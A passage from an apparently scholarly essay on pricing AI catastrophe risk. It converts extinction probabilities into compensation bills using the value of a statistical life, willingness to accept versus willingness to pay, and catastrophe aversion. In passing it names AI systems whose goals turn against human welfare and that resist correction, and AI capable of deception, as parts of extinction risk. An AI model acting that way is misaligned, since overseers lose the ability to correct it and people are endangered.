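All of this money would go to safety work and none to the people in danger. This matters most when safety work is ineffective. If research could not lower the risk at all, Jones's model would recommend spending nothing, but a developer that had to pay for the exposure would still owe each person $100,000. In the baseline, ten years of safety spending at 15.8 percent of GDP would still leave a risk of about 0.67 percent, and compensation for that risk would be about $67,000 per person.

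### What society would give up for safe AI

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach much larger numbers in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They assume AI makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year, and ask what share of its consumption society would give up every year, forever, to have that growth without the danger. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, it would give up 87.5 percent. Most of the sacrifice would come from wealth people don't yet have, and with such rapid growth they would be back at their original standard of living in about seven years.

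That calculation assumes that doubling people's consumption always adds the same amount to their welfare. Growiec and Prettner think it is more realistic to assume that each doubling adds less. In their preferred case, society should refuse AI altogether if the risk of immediate extinction is above 0.28 percent, and growth of 30 percent a year would not compensate people for even a 1 percent risk.

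The 0.28 percent limit depends on a questionable assumption about how well off people already are. The model measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to stay alive, and the published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At that level they have almost all the welfare that consumption can provide, so growth can add little. If they consumed 100 times the minimum, the limit would rise to about 6 percent. The 87.5 percent figure is less sensitive to this assumption and would fall only to about 77 percent.

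### From a safety budget to a compensation bill

A bill for exposure requires fewer assumptions than a safety budget, because it doesn't matter how well safety research works:

payment per person = probability of death × VSL

With a 1 percent risk and a VSL of $10 million, developers would owe $100,000 to each of about 340 million US residents. The total would be $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. At the Department of Transportation's current value, it would be $48 trillion. If the danger were spread over ten years, developers could pay the $34 trillion in installments of $3.4 trillion a year, about 12 percent of GDP.

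Extinction would kill everyone else too. Paying $100,000 to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost $820 trillion, about seven times the world's output in 2025, which the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts at $118 trillion.

Economists usually assume that people in poorer countries would pay less to avoid a risk because they have less money. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026), by a group led by the World Health Organization, therefore scales the American VSL to each country's average income. Under this rule, someone in a country with a tenth of American income would receive $10,000 for a 1 percent risk instead of $100,000, which raises a question of fairness. Since $100,000 is 1.18 times American output per head, everyone would receive 1.18 times their own country's output per head, and the world total would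 fall to about $139 trillion.

Pega and colleagues put the world's average VSL at 3.76 million international dollars, each of which buys in any country what a dollar buys in the United States. For a 1 percent risk, that gives a bill of about 305 trillion international dollars. Much of the gap between this figure and $139 trillion comes from the unit, since a dollar buys more in poor countries. The two bills equal about 1.5 and 1.2 years of world income, respectively, and the remaining difference comes mostly from the higher American VSL that Pega and colleagues start with.

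Scaling the VSL in proportion to income is also a guess where incomes are low, because most VSL studies come from richer countries. If a 1 percent difference in income changed the VSL by 1.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the person with a tenth of American income would receive only about $3,200.

Even the smallest of these bills is far above the $950 per person by 2100 that one of Soares's readers calculated. At $10 million a life, that reader's 0.38 percent risk would cost $38,000 per person, or 40 times as much.

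### How the probability moves the bill

Switching from the health department's lowest value of a statistical life (VSL) to its highest would roughly triple the bill, but the choice of probability could multiply it by thousands. *The Economics of p(doom)* collects probability estimates from several sources, including a campaign group's list of statements by prominent people. The table shows the bill for five of these estimates at $10 million a life, with the world total scaled to income.

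| Who made the estimate | What would happen | Probability | Payment per American | US total | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | "Doom," usually meaning extinction this century | Under 0.01% | Under $1,000 | Under $0.34 trillion | Under $1.4 trillion |
| Superforecasters | The same | 0.38% | $38,000 | $13 trillion | $53 trillion |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, March 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% | $300,000 | $102 trillion | $417 trillion |
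| Toby Ord, philosopher, 2020 | AI destroys humanity's long-term potential | About 10% | $1 million | $340 trillion | $1,390 trillion |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | "Doom," as above | About 50% | $5 million | $1,700 trillion | $6,950 trillion |

These people were not all estimating the same event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can include the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control, and people could survive either one. Paying the full VSL for these outcomes would treat survivors as if they had died. Metaculus users, like traders betting on extinction, would gain nothing from correctly predicting it, so their 3 percent estimate may be too low.

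The definition matters even more in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 study of 272 experts, because an event can count as a catastrophe just by costing more than $100 billion, even if it kills nobody. The experts give 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments take no new precautions. The highest figure is 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development, and it falls to 12 percent with cost-effective precautions.

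Suppose a catastrophe killed exactly a million people, chosen at random from the world's population. A 21.5 percent chance of that event would add about 1 in 38,000 to each person's risk of death, and the payment would be $262. Someone who mistook the 21.5 percent for a chance of extinction would calculate $2.15 million, about 8,200 times as much. In earlier forecasting tournaments, the estimates for 2030 of the chance of a disaster that would kill 800 million people ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent.

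People disagree even when they use the same definition. Growiec and Prettner break the chance of extinction into four questions: whether AI that can do all economically valuable work will arrive, whether it will take over important decisions, whether its goals will conflict with human welfare from the start, and, if they don't, whether it will later go wrong and resist correction. Answering 50 percent to each question gives a 19 percent chance of extinction, and answering 40 percent to each gives 10 percent. Few people could defend one set of answers over the other, but switching from the first to the second would cut the payment per American from $1.9 million to $1 million.

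### Who would choose the official probability

No agency appears to have set an official probability of AI catastrophe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* finds no standard method for calculating one. In the United States, whichever agency collected the money would probably set the probability, much as each agency now chooses its own VSL. It could survey a panel of experts and publish the result with a range, but it would have to decide how to combine their answers. The five estimates in the table have a median of 3 percent and an average of nearly 13 percent, so using the average instead of the median could quadruple the bill. If the payment went to the whole world, an international body would need to set the probability. The World Health Organization's work on the VSL suggests that such a body could at least agree on a method.

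An official number would also be vulnerable to politics. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, issued guidance that in some calculations valued a child's life at about $26 million, twice the value of an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, explaining in the Federal Register (2026) that the higher figure relied on only four surveys, some of them of parents in Milan and Orlando, and seemed to inflate the benefits of regulation. The commission also worried about lawsuits, since a court had recently struck down one of its rules partly because of arithmetic mistakes.

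Four surveys are weak evidence, but they at least asked people about existing risks that researchers can count. An estimate of extinction risk would be much easier to attack in court, unless Congress wrote the number or the method for choosing it into law.

Officials could also respond to the uncertainty by leaving the risk out. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on some of the health effects of ozone and fine particles because it considered the estimates too uncertain, which in practice counted those effects as worth nothing. The evidence that air pollution kills people is far stronger than the evidence for any particular probability of AI catastrophe, so an agency that didn't want to charge developers could easily use uncertainty as an excuse.

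### Using a price for small risks on a large one

Even with a perfect estimate of the probability, using the VSL would be a problem because economists derive it from much smaller risks, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. The EPA says its rules typically change people's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1 percent risk is ten times the top of that range, and a 10 percent risk is a hundred times.

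Multiplying a risk by the VSL assumes the price rises in proportion to the risk. That is a reasonable shortcut between 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000, but it fails badly for large risks. Since hardly anyone would agree to die for $10 million, the price people would accept must at some point rise faster than the risk, as it does in Linnerooth's model.

By contrast, the amount people would pay to avoid a risk is limited by how much money they have. A family with $300,000 could not offer $1 million per person to escape a 10 percent risk. For large risks, the VSL can therefore overstate what people would pay and understate what they would accept.

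The VSL may also leave out the value people place on protecting others. The EPA cites studies in which people would pay more to reduce a risk if that also protects others. A worker's hazard pay covers only the worker's own danger, but an AI catastrophe could also kill the worker's children.

A developer would probably have to offer Americans more than $34 trillion in total to get them to accept a 1 percent risk. For a 10 percent risk, the $340 trillion in the table is probably much too low, and the VSL is of little use in finding a better figure.

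## Why the price people would accept exceeds what they would pay

Suppose a new AI model would add 1 percentage point to everyone's risk of death. A government could ask people how much they would pay to stop the developer (WTP), or how much they would want for letting it go ahead (WTA). Both questions concern the same danger, but the first assumes that the developer may impose the risk unless the public pays it not to, while the second assumes that people have a right to their safety and that the developer must pay them to accept the risk.

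*A Review of WTA/WTP Studies* (Horowitz and McConnell, 1999) uses undeveloped land to show why this choice matters. If a landowner has the right to build, the public must pay to preserve the land. If the public holds that right, the landowner must pay to build. If people want seven times as much to give up open land as they would pay to protect it, they would preserve roughly seven times as much land when the public holds the right.

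Anyone who agrees with Soares that developers are taking something from people should therefore use WTA. The level of risk people are used to is a poor guide to whether to ask what they would accept or what they would pay, because people who have adapted to a new risk may see any reduction in it as a gain. A developer that imposed a risk first and asked about payment ten years later could then argue for the lower figure.

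Using WTA can also block changes that would save lives overall. *The Willingness to Accept Value of Statistical Life* (Guria, Leung et al., 2005) describes a hypothetical $50 million scheme that diverts traffic, preventing 50 deaths in one area and causing 25 in another. If every death is valued at $4 million, the net saving of 25 lives is worth $100 million, which exceeds the scheme's cost, so it passes. If the added deaths are valued at $10 million each because the second area's residents are losing safety, the total cost, including the $50 million for the scheme, rises to $300 million. The benefit is only $200 million, so the scheme fails.

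An AI system that cured some people and endangered others would raise the same problem. Part of the answer is to add up all the changes in each person's risk. Someone whose chance of dying falls by 2 percentage points because of AI medicine and rises by 1 point because of AI accidents is safer overall. But a healthy person who faces only the added danger is less safe, no matter how many other people the medicine saves.

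### How large the gap is

Guria and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 New Zealanders in 1997 and 1998. Interviewers asked them to imagine that their household had to move and could choose between two areas. One had the same road safety and cost of living as their present home. The other was cheaper, but everyone in the household would be 20 percent more likely to be killed or injured on the roads there. A computer raised or lowered the saving until the respondent found the choice hard, and that figure was the household's WTA. To find WTP, the interviewers replaced the more dangerous area with one that was safer and more expensive than the present home.

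Among those who valued a 20 percent change in both directions, the median willingness to pay (WTP) was 275 New Zealand dollars a year and the median willingness to accept (WTA) was $2,250, about eight times as much. More than 90 people said that no finite sum would be enough. Guria and colleagues counted those refusals, and every answer above $20,000, as $20,000, but the average WTA was still $6,280, compared with an average WTP of $1,672.

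The difference would matter a great deal to anyone receiving the money. If the government had made the roads 20 percent more dangerous and paid each household $275 a year, more than 70 percent of households would have received less than they said they would accept.

The gap also appears for goods other than road safety. Horowitz and McConnell collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolates to nuclear waste sites, and found that WTA averaged about seven times WTP, though the median ratio was 2.6. The average ratio was 2.9 for ordinary private goods such as mugs and pens, and 10 for health and safety. Tunçel and Hammitt's later meta-analysis found smaller ratios, 3.28 overall and 5.09 for health and safety. It also found a narrower gap when people had experience of valuing the good in real markets.

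For health and safety, a ratio of about five therefore seems a better guide than ten, but both averages may leave out some of the highest demands. Horowitz and McConnell suspect experiments with extremely high WTAs are less likely to be published. They also excluded a 1985 survey by Jones-Lee, Hammerton and Philips because 81 percent of its respondents would not accept the trade on any terms.

### Workers who change jobs

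The best evidence against a gap comes from people changing jobs. *Willingness to accept equals willingness to pay for labor market estimates* (Kniesner, Viscusi and Ziliak, 2014) uses a survey that followed American men from 1993 to 2001. The raise a worker gets for moving to a more dangerous job gives some indication of his WTA, and the pay cut he takes for a safer job gives some indication of his WTP. The baseline VSL estimates were $7.7 million and $8.3 million in 2001 dollars, and the difference between moves toward danger and moves toward safety was not statistically significant.

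Kniesner and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers might differ from people in experiments. They choose jobs repeatedly, learn about the dangers from experience and have far more at stake than someone trading a coffee mug. A bias in the data should also have made a gap easier to find. Workers who accept a riskier job may be getting more than the least they would have taken, which makes WTA look higher than it is.

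This finding should make us cautious about multiplying the official VSL by five. Most of the studies behind the VSL compare wages, and a wage premium is already a price at which someone has accepted danger. The right payment for a 1 percent risk could therefore be close to $100,000, which is 1 percent of the $10 million VSL. If the $10 million measured only what people would pay for safety, the survey ratio would raise the payment to about $500,000.

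But the job data describe people who chose to change jobs. A worker who would not take a more dangerous job for any realistic raise stays where he is, so the data do not include his price. A developer that endangered everyone would have to compensate him too. The risks in these jobs were also small and familiar compared with those that many experts attribute to AI.

### Why people might ask for more

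Economists traditionally expected willingness to accept (WTA) to exceed willingness to pay (WTP) by a few percent at most when the risk is small. The explanation for a much larger gap affects what a developer should pay. The developer could fairly pay less than people ask if they are exaggerating to bargain, but not if they really would feel that much worse off.

Loss aversion is the most common explanation. People judge changes from where they stand now and dislike losing something more than they like gaining it. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, by Brown, Imai and colleagues, compiles 607 estimates of this effect from 150 articles. Kniesner and colleagues show that loss aversion can create the gap by lowering WTP or by raising WTA. If a pay cut hurts twice as much as an equal raise pleases, a worker will give up only about half as much pay for safety, so WTP falls.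 If the worker is instead averse to an increase in danger, WTA rises. A developer would owe more than the usual figure only in the second case, because the first leaves WTA unchanged.

Another possibility is that safety has few substitutes. Money compensates people well when they can use it to replace what they lost, as with a candy bar. In an experiment by Shogren and colleagues, the gap for candy bars disappeared as people gained trading experience, but it persisted for a sandwich that carried a small risk of food poisoning. Guria and colleagues doubt that this can explain ratios as large as those in their survey, since people trade safety for convenience whenever they drive instead of taking a bus. That is a good reply for road risks, and someone could also offset a tiny risk from AI by driving less, but few people could offset a risk of several percent.

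Income explains little of the New Zealand gap, because most households could afford far more than $275 a year. Income matters much more when the risk is large.

The remaining explanations concern the surveys themselves. Respondents may habitually name a low price when buying and a high one when selling. Some may refuse every offer as a protest against a government that would put them in danger. Respondents may also think about how unlikely an accident is when asked to buy safety, but imagine the accident and their regret at having taken the money when asked to sell it.

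These effects are probably real, but they don't seem to explain most of the gap. Horowitz and McConnell found that experiments with real payments produced ratios similar to those with hypothetical payments. Experiments that gave people a reason to answer honestly produced higher ratios, but if bargaining caused the gap, the ratios should have been lower. In New Zealand, neither the order of the questions nor the first price on the screen made a significant difference, and Guria and colleagues concluded that loss aversion was the most likely cause. Protest would probably be a bigger problem in a survey about AI companies than in one about roads.

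### What happens when the risk is large

For large risks, the price people would accept (WTA) would exceed what they would pay (WTP) even if they had no loss aversion and answered every question perfectly. This is because extra money benefits people less as they get richer and not at all once they are dead. *A Prescriptive Model for Health Safety and Consumption Decisions* (2022) derives both prices from a person's preferences about health and spending, but a much simpler model also shows the effect.

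Let *w* be a person's wealth as a multiple of what they have now, including future earnings, so that *w* = 1 today. Their utility is:

- (k + 1) − 1/w if they are alive
- 0 if they are dead

Utility at present wealth is *k*. Near that point, a small increase in wealth, measured as a fraction of present wealth, adds the same amount of utility. A tiny risk *p* of death lowers expected utility by *pk*, so the person would want a fraction *pk* of their wealth in return. That makes *k* the value of a statistical life (VSL) divided by the person's wealth. With a VSL of $10 million and lifetime wealth of $2 million, *k* is 5.

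Someone who pays a share *x* of their wealth to remove the risk must be as well off afterward as they would have been facing it:

(k + 1) − 1/(1 − x) = (1 − p)k

WTP = x = pk ÷ (1 + pk)

Someone who takes the risk for a payment *y* must be as well off as if they had neither:

(1 − p) × [(k + 1) − 1/(1 + y)] = k

WTA = y = pk ÷ [1 − (k + 1)p]

The table applies these formulas to the person with $2 million, next to the simple method of multiplying the risk by the VSL.

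| Added risk of death | Risk × VSL | WTP | WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $999.50 | $1,000.60 |
| 1% | $100,000 | $95,000 | $106,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $400,000 | $714,000 |
| 10% | $1 million | $667,000 | $2.5 million |
| 15% | $1.5 million | $857,000 | $15 million |
| 1 in 6 | $1.67 million | $909,000 | No sum is enough |

At the risk in the hazard-pay example, WTA and WTP differ by only about a dollar, so if WTA is five times WTP at that level, the difference must come from something the model leaves out. At a 1 percent risk, WTA is only 12 percent above WTP. At 10 percent, it is almost four times as high, and the simple method gives a figure well below half of what the person would need.

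No sum is enough at one in six because wealth can never raise this person's utility above 6. Even with unlimited money, a one-in-six chance of death reduces their expected utility to 5, which is what they have already. In general, the highest risk that money can compensate for is 1/(*k* + 1). Jones's limit of one in seven, before he allowed for ordinary growth, follows from the same formula with *k* = 6.

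The limit falls sharply as *k* rises. Someone whose VSL equals their lifetime wealth would accept a risk of up to 50 percent for enough money. If the VSL is ten times their wealth, the limit is about 9 percent, and if it is a hundred times, about 1 percent. With *k* at 5, enough money could still compensate someone for the 5 percent chance of an extinction-level event that the median expert estimates, but no amount could compensate them for the 50 percent chance that Geoffrey Hinton estimates.

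Developers can't avoid the limit by dividing the risk among themselves. If one developer imposed a 5 percent risk and paid this person $714,000, a second that added an independent 5 percent risk would owe about $1.6 million. The second payment is larger because the person is already richer, so more money helps less, and because they are less likely to live to spend it.

All of this depends on utility having an upper bound. If every doubling of wealth added the same amount of utility forever, any risk short of certain death would have a price. With *k* still at 5, a one-in-six risk would cost $3.4 million and a 50 percent risk about $295 million. Many economists still assume an upper bound, partly because of the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a person would pay any sum to play a coin-tossing game whose prize keeps doubling. For AI, the choice makes little practical difference at the highest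 risks, because paying $295 million to everyone alive would take about 20,000 years of the world's present output.

The limit also does not rule out compensation in forms other than money. Extra years of life could make up for a larger risk than money could, as they did in Jones's model.

### One person who won't sell

One of Soares's readers objected that a single rich person could make his scheme unaffordable, because developers would have to satisfy everyone at once. The reader would accept a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but someone in the same position who already had $50 million would refuse any amount.

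The model supports this. If the person with $2 million became 25 times richer and kept the same preferences, their utility would be 5.96 out of a possible 6, leaving so little to gain that no payment could make up for a risk above 0.67 percent. The exact figure is not very reliable, because the same curve implies an implausible VSL of about $7.5 billion for this person. But a billionaire would probably be harder to compensate than most people, and a developer that needed everyone's acceptance would need theirs too.

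Even someone of modest means can make the total bill infinite by refusing every offer, because one infinite answer makes the average willingness to accept (WTA) infinite. Others would pretend to refuse in the hope of a better offer.

A government could remove the incentive to exaggerate by paying everyone the same fixed sum. It would then have to decide how many people to pay less than they would accept. In New Zealand, a payment of $5,000 a year, more than twice the median WTA, would still have been too little for about 30 percent of households. Governments already pay some owners less than they would accept when taking land for roads.

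If defenders of advance payment insist, as Soares does, that every person must prefer having both the money and the risk to having neither, one sincere refusal is enough to stop the project. People who believe each person should have a veto will see this as a merit. If defenders instead accept a fixed payment, the scheme becomes workable for small risks, but it no longer leaves everyone as well off as before.

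### A one-in-a-billion pill

Some people refuse even minute risks. *Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) describes a 1998 survey in which 64 members of a French economics research center said whether they would swallow one of a billion identical pills, exactly one of which was lethal, for a million francs (about $170,000). At a VSL of $10 million, the risk is worth one cent. Yet 33 of the 64 refused, as did 77 of the 120 people who answered the same question in 2009.

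The choice was hypothetical, so nobody would have swallowed a pill or received any money. People who refused presumably took larger risks on the way to work, and one respondent switched from no to yes for that reason. But the respondents were unusually good with numbers, so confusion about small probabilities is unlikely to explain the refusals. Of the 57 people who answered both times, 15 changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had had children between their two answers.

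Chanel and Chichilnisky blame the standard assumption in expected utility theory that a sufficiently unlikely outcome can't change which option a person prefers. Kenneth Arrow noticed that this assumption oddly implies that someone who prefers a cent to nothing should accept some tiny risk of death for the cent. Chanel and Chichilnisky's alternative adds a second term to expected utility that gives full weight to rare catastrophes. Under this theory, a person may refuse any risk of death, however small, for one cent and still accept some risk for a billion dollars.

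The experiment suggests that a developer could not assume people would accept a tiny risk for a correspondingly tiny payment. It doesn't show that people would refuse at any price, since several respondents said only that the amount was too small.

### How to narrow the range

A better estimate for AI would start with questions about risks as large as the one AI poses. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, report that people's answers responded even weakly to the size of the risk in fewer than 20 percent of 405 estimates of the value of a statistical life. They propose asking about risks of whole percentages, which people understand and remember better, and then correcting the answers to recover the price of a tiny risk. A survey on AI could skip that correction because its purpose would be to find the price of the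 large risk.

Researchers could randomly assign people an added risk of 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 percent over ten years and use the New Zealand method of repeated choices to find both WTP and WTA. If the gap were about the same at every level, loss aversion would be the more likely cause. If it grew sharply with the risk, as in the table, the declining value of each additional dollar would matter more.

A survey would also need to measure how much danger respondents think they already face. As Herrera-Araujo and colleagues explain, a person playing Russian roulette should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one, because money is worth less to someone who will probably die anyway.

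Interviewers could also test the limit directly by asking people the highest risk of death they would take for unlimited wealth. In the model above, an answer of 5 percent implies a *k* of 19, and 2 percent implies a *k* of 49. Interviewers should ask those who refuse any risk whether they object to the danger, to the company or to being paid at all, since only an objection to the danger is about price.

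No one could ethically run the experiment with real risks of this size. Economists could instead study people who already get offers of unusually dangerous work from employers or armies, and record which offers they accept or turn down.

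## Whether the price changes when everyone would die together

The $820 trillion bill for a 1 percent risk is the sum of what each person might accept for their own danger, so it would be the same for two different risks. In the first, each of the world's 8.2 billion people faces a separate 1 percent chance of death, and about 82 million people would die, almost certainly within 40,000 of that number. In the second, there is a 99 percent chance that nobody dies and a 1 percent chance that everyone does.

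A 1% chance that everyone dies together causes 82 million deaths on average, and so does a separate 1% chance of death for each person. Someone who cared only about their own survival should ask the same price for either risk, about $100,000 at the usual $10 million a life, because their own chance of dying is the same. But most people also care what happens to everyone else, which could raise or lower their price for the shared risk.

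Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call one risk more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first has a wider spread of possible death tolls. People are catastrophe averse if they prefer the less catastrophic risk, and catastrophe accepting if they prefer the more catastrophic one. Standard cost-benefit analysis is neutral, because it multiplies expected deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL), whether or not the deaths would happen together.

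### What people would lose besides their own lives

Each child faces a 1 percent chance of death whether the risks are separate or everyone would die together, so the danger to their children alone doesn't give parents a reason to charge more for the shared risk. But with separate risks, the rest of the family would probably survive if one member died. A parent's children could then inherit the house and whatever the developer paid, while an extinction would leave nobody to inherit them.

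This makes little difference to the payment when the risk is small. If a parent values a dollar left to the children half as much as a dollar to spend, the payment for the shared risk would have to be about 0.5 percent larger, or $500 on $100,000.

Losing work meant to outlast a person, such as teaching an endangered language, could matter far more. If the teacher valued humanity's continued existence, apart from the lives of people now alive, as highly as their own life, the shared risk would cost $200,000 instead of $100,000.

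How much future generations add to the price depends on whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, if the planet stayed fit for life. Kent asks readers this question in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The two disasters kill nearly the same number of people, so anyone who thinks the first is far worse must place a high value on people who would have lived later. Kent does, and roughly estimates that 100 quadrillion people could live during the Earth's remaining billion years. Nobody could pay those people, but someone alive today who cares about them could ask for more money to bear the risk.

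Extinction would also leave nobody to share the losses. Under the separate risks, more than 8 billion survivors could raise orphans and keep hospitals open, and 5 percent of one year's world output could pay about $72,000 for each death. But extinction would leave no orphans either, so the lack of survivors to help is a better reason to charge more for disasters that kill most people than for extinction.

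Cass Sunstein compares three dangers that each cause 200 deaths on average: a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, an even chance of killing 400, and the certainty of killing 200. Rheinberger and Treich report that Sunstein would address the one-in-a-million danger first. He thinks losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of all Americans at the time, would do society much more than a million times the harm of losing 200.

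### What dying together would spare people

The economist Thomas Schelling gave an argument on the other side in 1968. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. If they fly separately, one of them will certainly die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that they all live and a one-in-four chance that they all die. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but flying together nearly eliminates the chance that any of them will be left to grieve. Schelling thought it should be possible to persuade them to take the same plane.

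American presidents and vice presidents travel separately for the opposite reason, because the country needs one of them alive. Extinction resembles both cases, since it would spare people grief but leave nobody to carry on.

The grief is considerable. Under the separate 1 percent risks, a person with four close relatives or friends has about a 3.9 percent chance of surviving and losing at least one of them. If everyone had four such people, about 320 million survivors would be in mourning. The shared risk would leave no mourners at all. For a person in this position, it is the worse of the two risks if:

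1% × value of humanity's continued existence > 3.9% × cost of grief

If avoiding that grief is worth $500,000 to someone, the grief adds $19,500 to the price of the separate risks. The shared risk is worse only if this person values humanity's survival at more than $1.95 million. Many people would probably value it more highly, but some would not. A payment based on the VSL alone leaves out both the grief and the value of humanity's survival.

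### What people say about smaller accidents

Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results on how people choose between risks to other people's lives. Thirteen found catastrophe acceptance, three found catastrophe aversion and three were mixed. In one survey of 222 people, 67 percent thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents on the London Underground were worse than the same number in a single accident, while 20 percent thought the single accident was worse.

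Fairness explains some of these results. In one experiment, 53 people had to divide a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10 percent risk of death. Double doses for half the islanders would lower their risk to 5 percent but leave the rest at 15 percent. Ten people would die on average under either plan. All but one participant chose equal doses, even though this made the death toll slightly less predictable. We can learn little about extinction from this result, because the separate and shared risks both give everyone the same chance of dying.

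People may also react less to each additional death as the total grows. Rheinberger's study of road accidents implies that people judge a crash killing 1,000 to be only about as bad as 331 separate deaths. The same formula would make human extinction only about as bad as 213 million separate deaths, which is a good reason not to apply it at that scale.

Answers also depend on the wording. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease threatening 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other was a gamble that would save either everyone or no one. When the question described how many would die, 78 percent preferred the gamble, compared with 28 percent when it described how many would be saved.

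Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and all the choices about lives were hypothetical. The accidents also left society intact. One of the few studies that found catastrophe aversion asked about nuclear accidents, which people dread and can't control. AI risk is more like nuclear accidents than road accidents in those respects. A regulator would find little reason in the surveys to charge less for extinction than for separate deaths, and no reliable estimate of how much more to charge.

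Economic theory doesn't settle the matter either. A planner who dislikes unequal outcomes may prefer an even chance that two people both live or both die to the certainty that exactly one of them dies. Such a planner would count the absence of survivors as an advantage of extinction. A planner who looks only at each person's prospects beforehand is indifferent between the even chance and the certain single death.

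### Deaths in the economics of catastrophe

Economists have usually modeled a catastrophe as a fall in consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, also model disasters that kill a random share of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. Their example is a pandemic like the one in 1918 and 1919, which killed about 4 to 5 percent of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on output.

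Martin and Pindyck use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to convert deaths in a catastrophe into an equivalent loss of consumption. Estimates of the VSL average about seven times what a person consumes in a lifetime, so a 1 percent chance of death is roughly as bad as losing 7 percent of lifetime consumption. They find that society should be willing to give up more than 10 percent of its consumption every year to prevent major pandemics, and that part of that willingness comes from the separate danger of economic collapse. Because what people would pay to remove one catastrophe depends on the others they face, a price for AI risk that ignored other dangers could be wrong.

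This conversion doesn't work for extinction. With the VSL at seven times lifetime consumption, even a 15 percent risk of death would cost more than a person will ever consume. Martin and Pindyck warn that the VSL multiplied by a country's population can easily exceed the present value of the country's next 40 years of output. They also designed their model for disasters that leave survivors with their old standard of living.

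### Posner's price for a physics experiment

Richard Posner's 2004 book on catastrophic risk did put a price on the end of the world. One of its examples was a particle collider that began operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000. In the scenario people feared, its collisions would create a strange form of matter that converted everything it touched, until the Earth was a sphere about 100 meters across. As Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, explains, Posner took six billion deaths, doubled them to account for future lives and valued each life at $50,000:

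6 billion × 2 × $50,000 = $600 trillion

With a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster each year, the expected cost was:

$600 trillion ÷ 10 million = $60 million a year

Divided among everyone then alive, that is one cent per person a year. It still made the project's costs exceed its benefits, because over ten years the risk had a present cost of about $500 million, while the collider's other benefits exceeded its other costs by only $400 million.

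The $50,000 value per life was unusually low. Posner accepted a few million dollars per life for ordinary risks but divided that by about a hundred when the probability of death was below one in a million. Parson finds none of the arguments for this discount persuasive, and calculates that a conventional value would raise the cost of the disaster 40 to 100 times. The expected cost would then be $2.4 billion to $6 billion a year. Posner's rule would also reward a company for splitting a risk into smaller ones. A developer with a 1 in 100,000 risk could split it among 20 training runs, each with a 1 in 2 million risk, and cut its bill by about 99 percent.

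In the same book, Posner valued preventing human extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, or $28 million for each of 12 billion people. That is 560 times the $600 trillion in the collider example. According to Rheinberger and Treich, Posner chose the higher value to reflect the horror of extinction. So he lowered the value in one calculation because the probability was tiny and raised it in the other because the outcome was horrible, although the same kind of event has both features.

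Parson also shows that a different risk estimate can easily reverse the verdict on the collider. A team at the European laboratory CERN had calculated an upper limit of 1 in 500 million a year. If that were the actual risk, its present cost would fall from $500 million to $10 million and the project would be worthwhile again. Parson thinks people will make such a decision according to whether they value restraint or the pursuit of knowledge more, and may then construct numbers to justify it.

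That criticism is fair when the risk is one in 10 million. At 1 percent the conclusion would hold up better, because valuing the life of each person now alive at only $50,000, and future lives at nothing, would still produce a bill of $4.1 trillion. The dispute would then be mainly about the probability.

Kent questioned how people were using the collider probabilities before Posner's book appeared. The physicists' figures were upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk may have been zero. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* reports that Posner gave a talk using an initial figure of 1 in 500,000 without mentioning later calculations that put the risk far lower.

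But Kent also thought the physicists were too reassured by small probabilities. The CERN team had described a risk limit of 2 in 100 million over ten years as safe. With six billion people alive, that limit allows for 120 expected deaths, and Kent thought it clear that no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

British rules for nuclear waste treated a risk above one in a million a year as unacceptable even if the accident would kill only about five people. Scaling this up to the world's population, Kent argues that the annual risk of extinction should be far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, or 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> if future lives count. At Posner's values, a 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> risk would cost the whole world 60 cents a year. Kent's 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> limit is 100 million times smaller than the risk Posner was prepared to weigh against the collider's benefits.

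Kent's scaling assumes that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as killing the expected number of people for certain. Most of the survey results contradict this for ordinary accidents. The loss of future generations is a better reason to accept Kent's assumption for extinction.

### Not knowing who will die

All these calculations price a risk before anyone knows the outcome. Broome (1978) argues in *Trying to Value a Life* that this takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. A project that will kill a known person can't pass a compensation test, so economists instead ask what everyone would accept for bearing a small risk.

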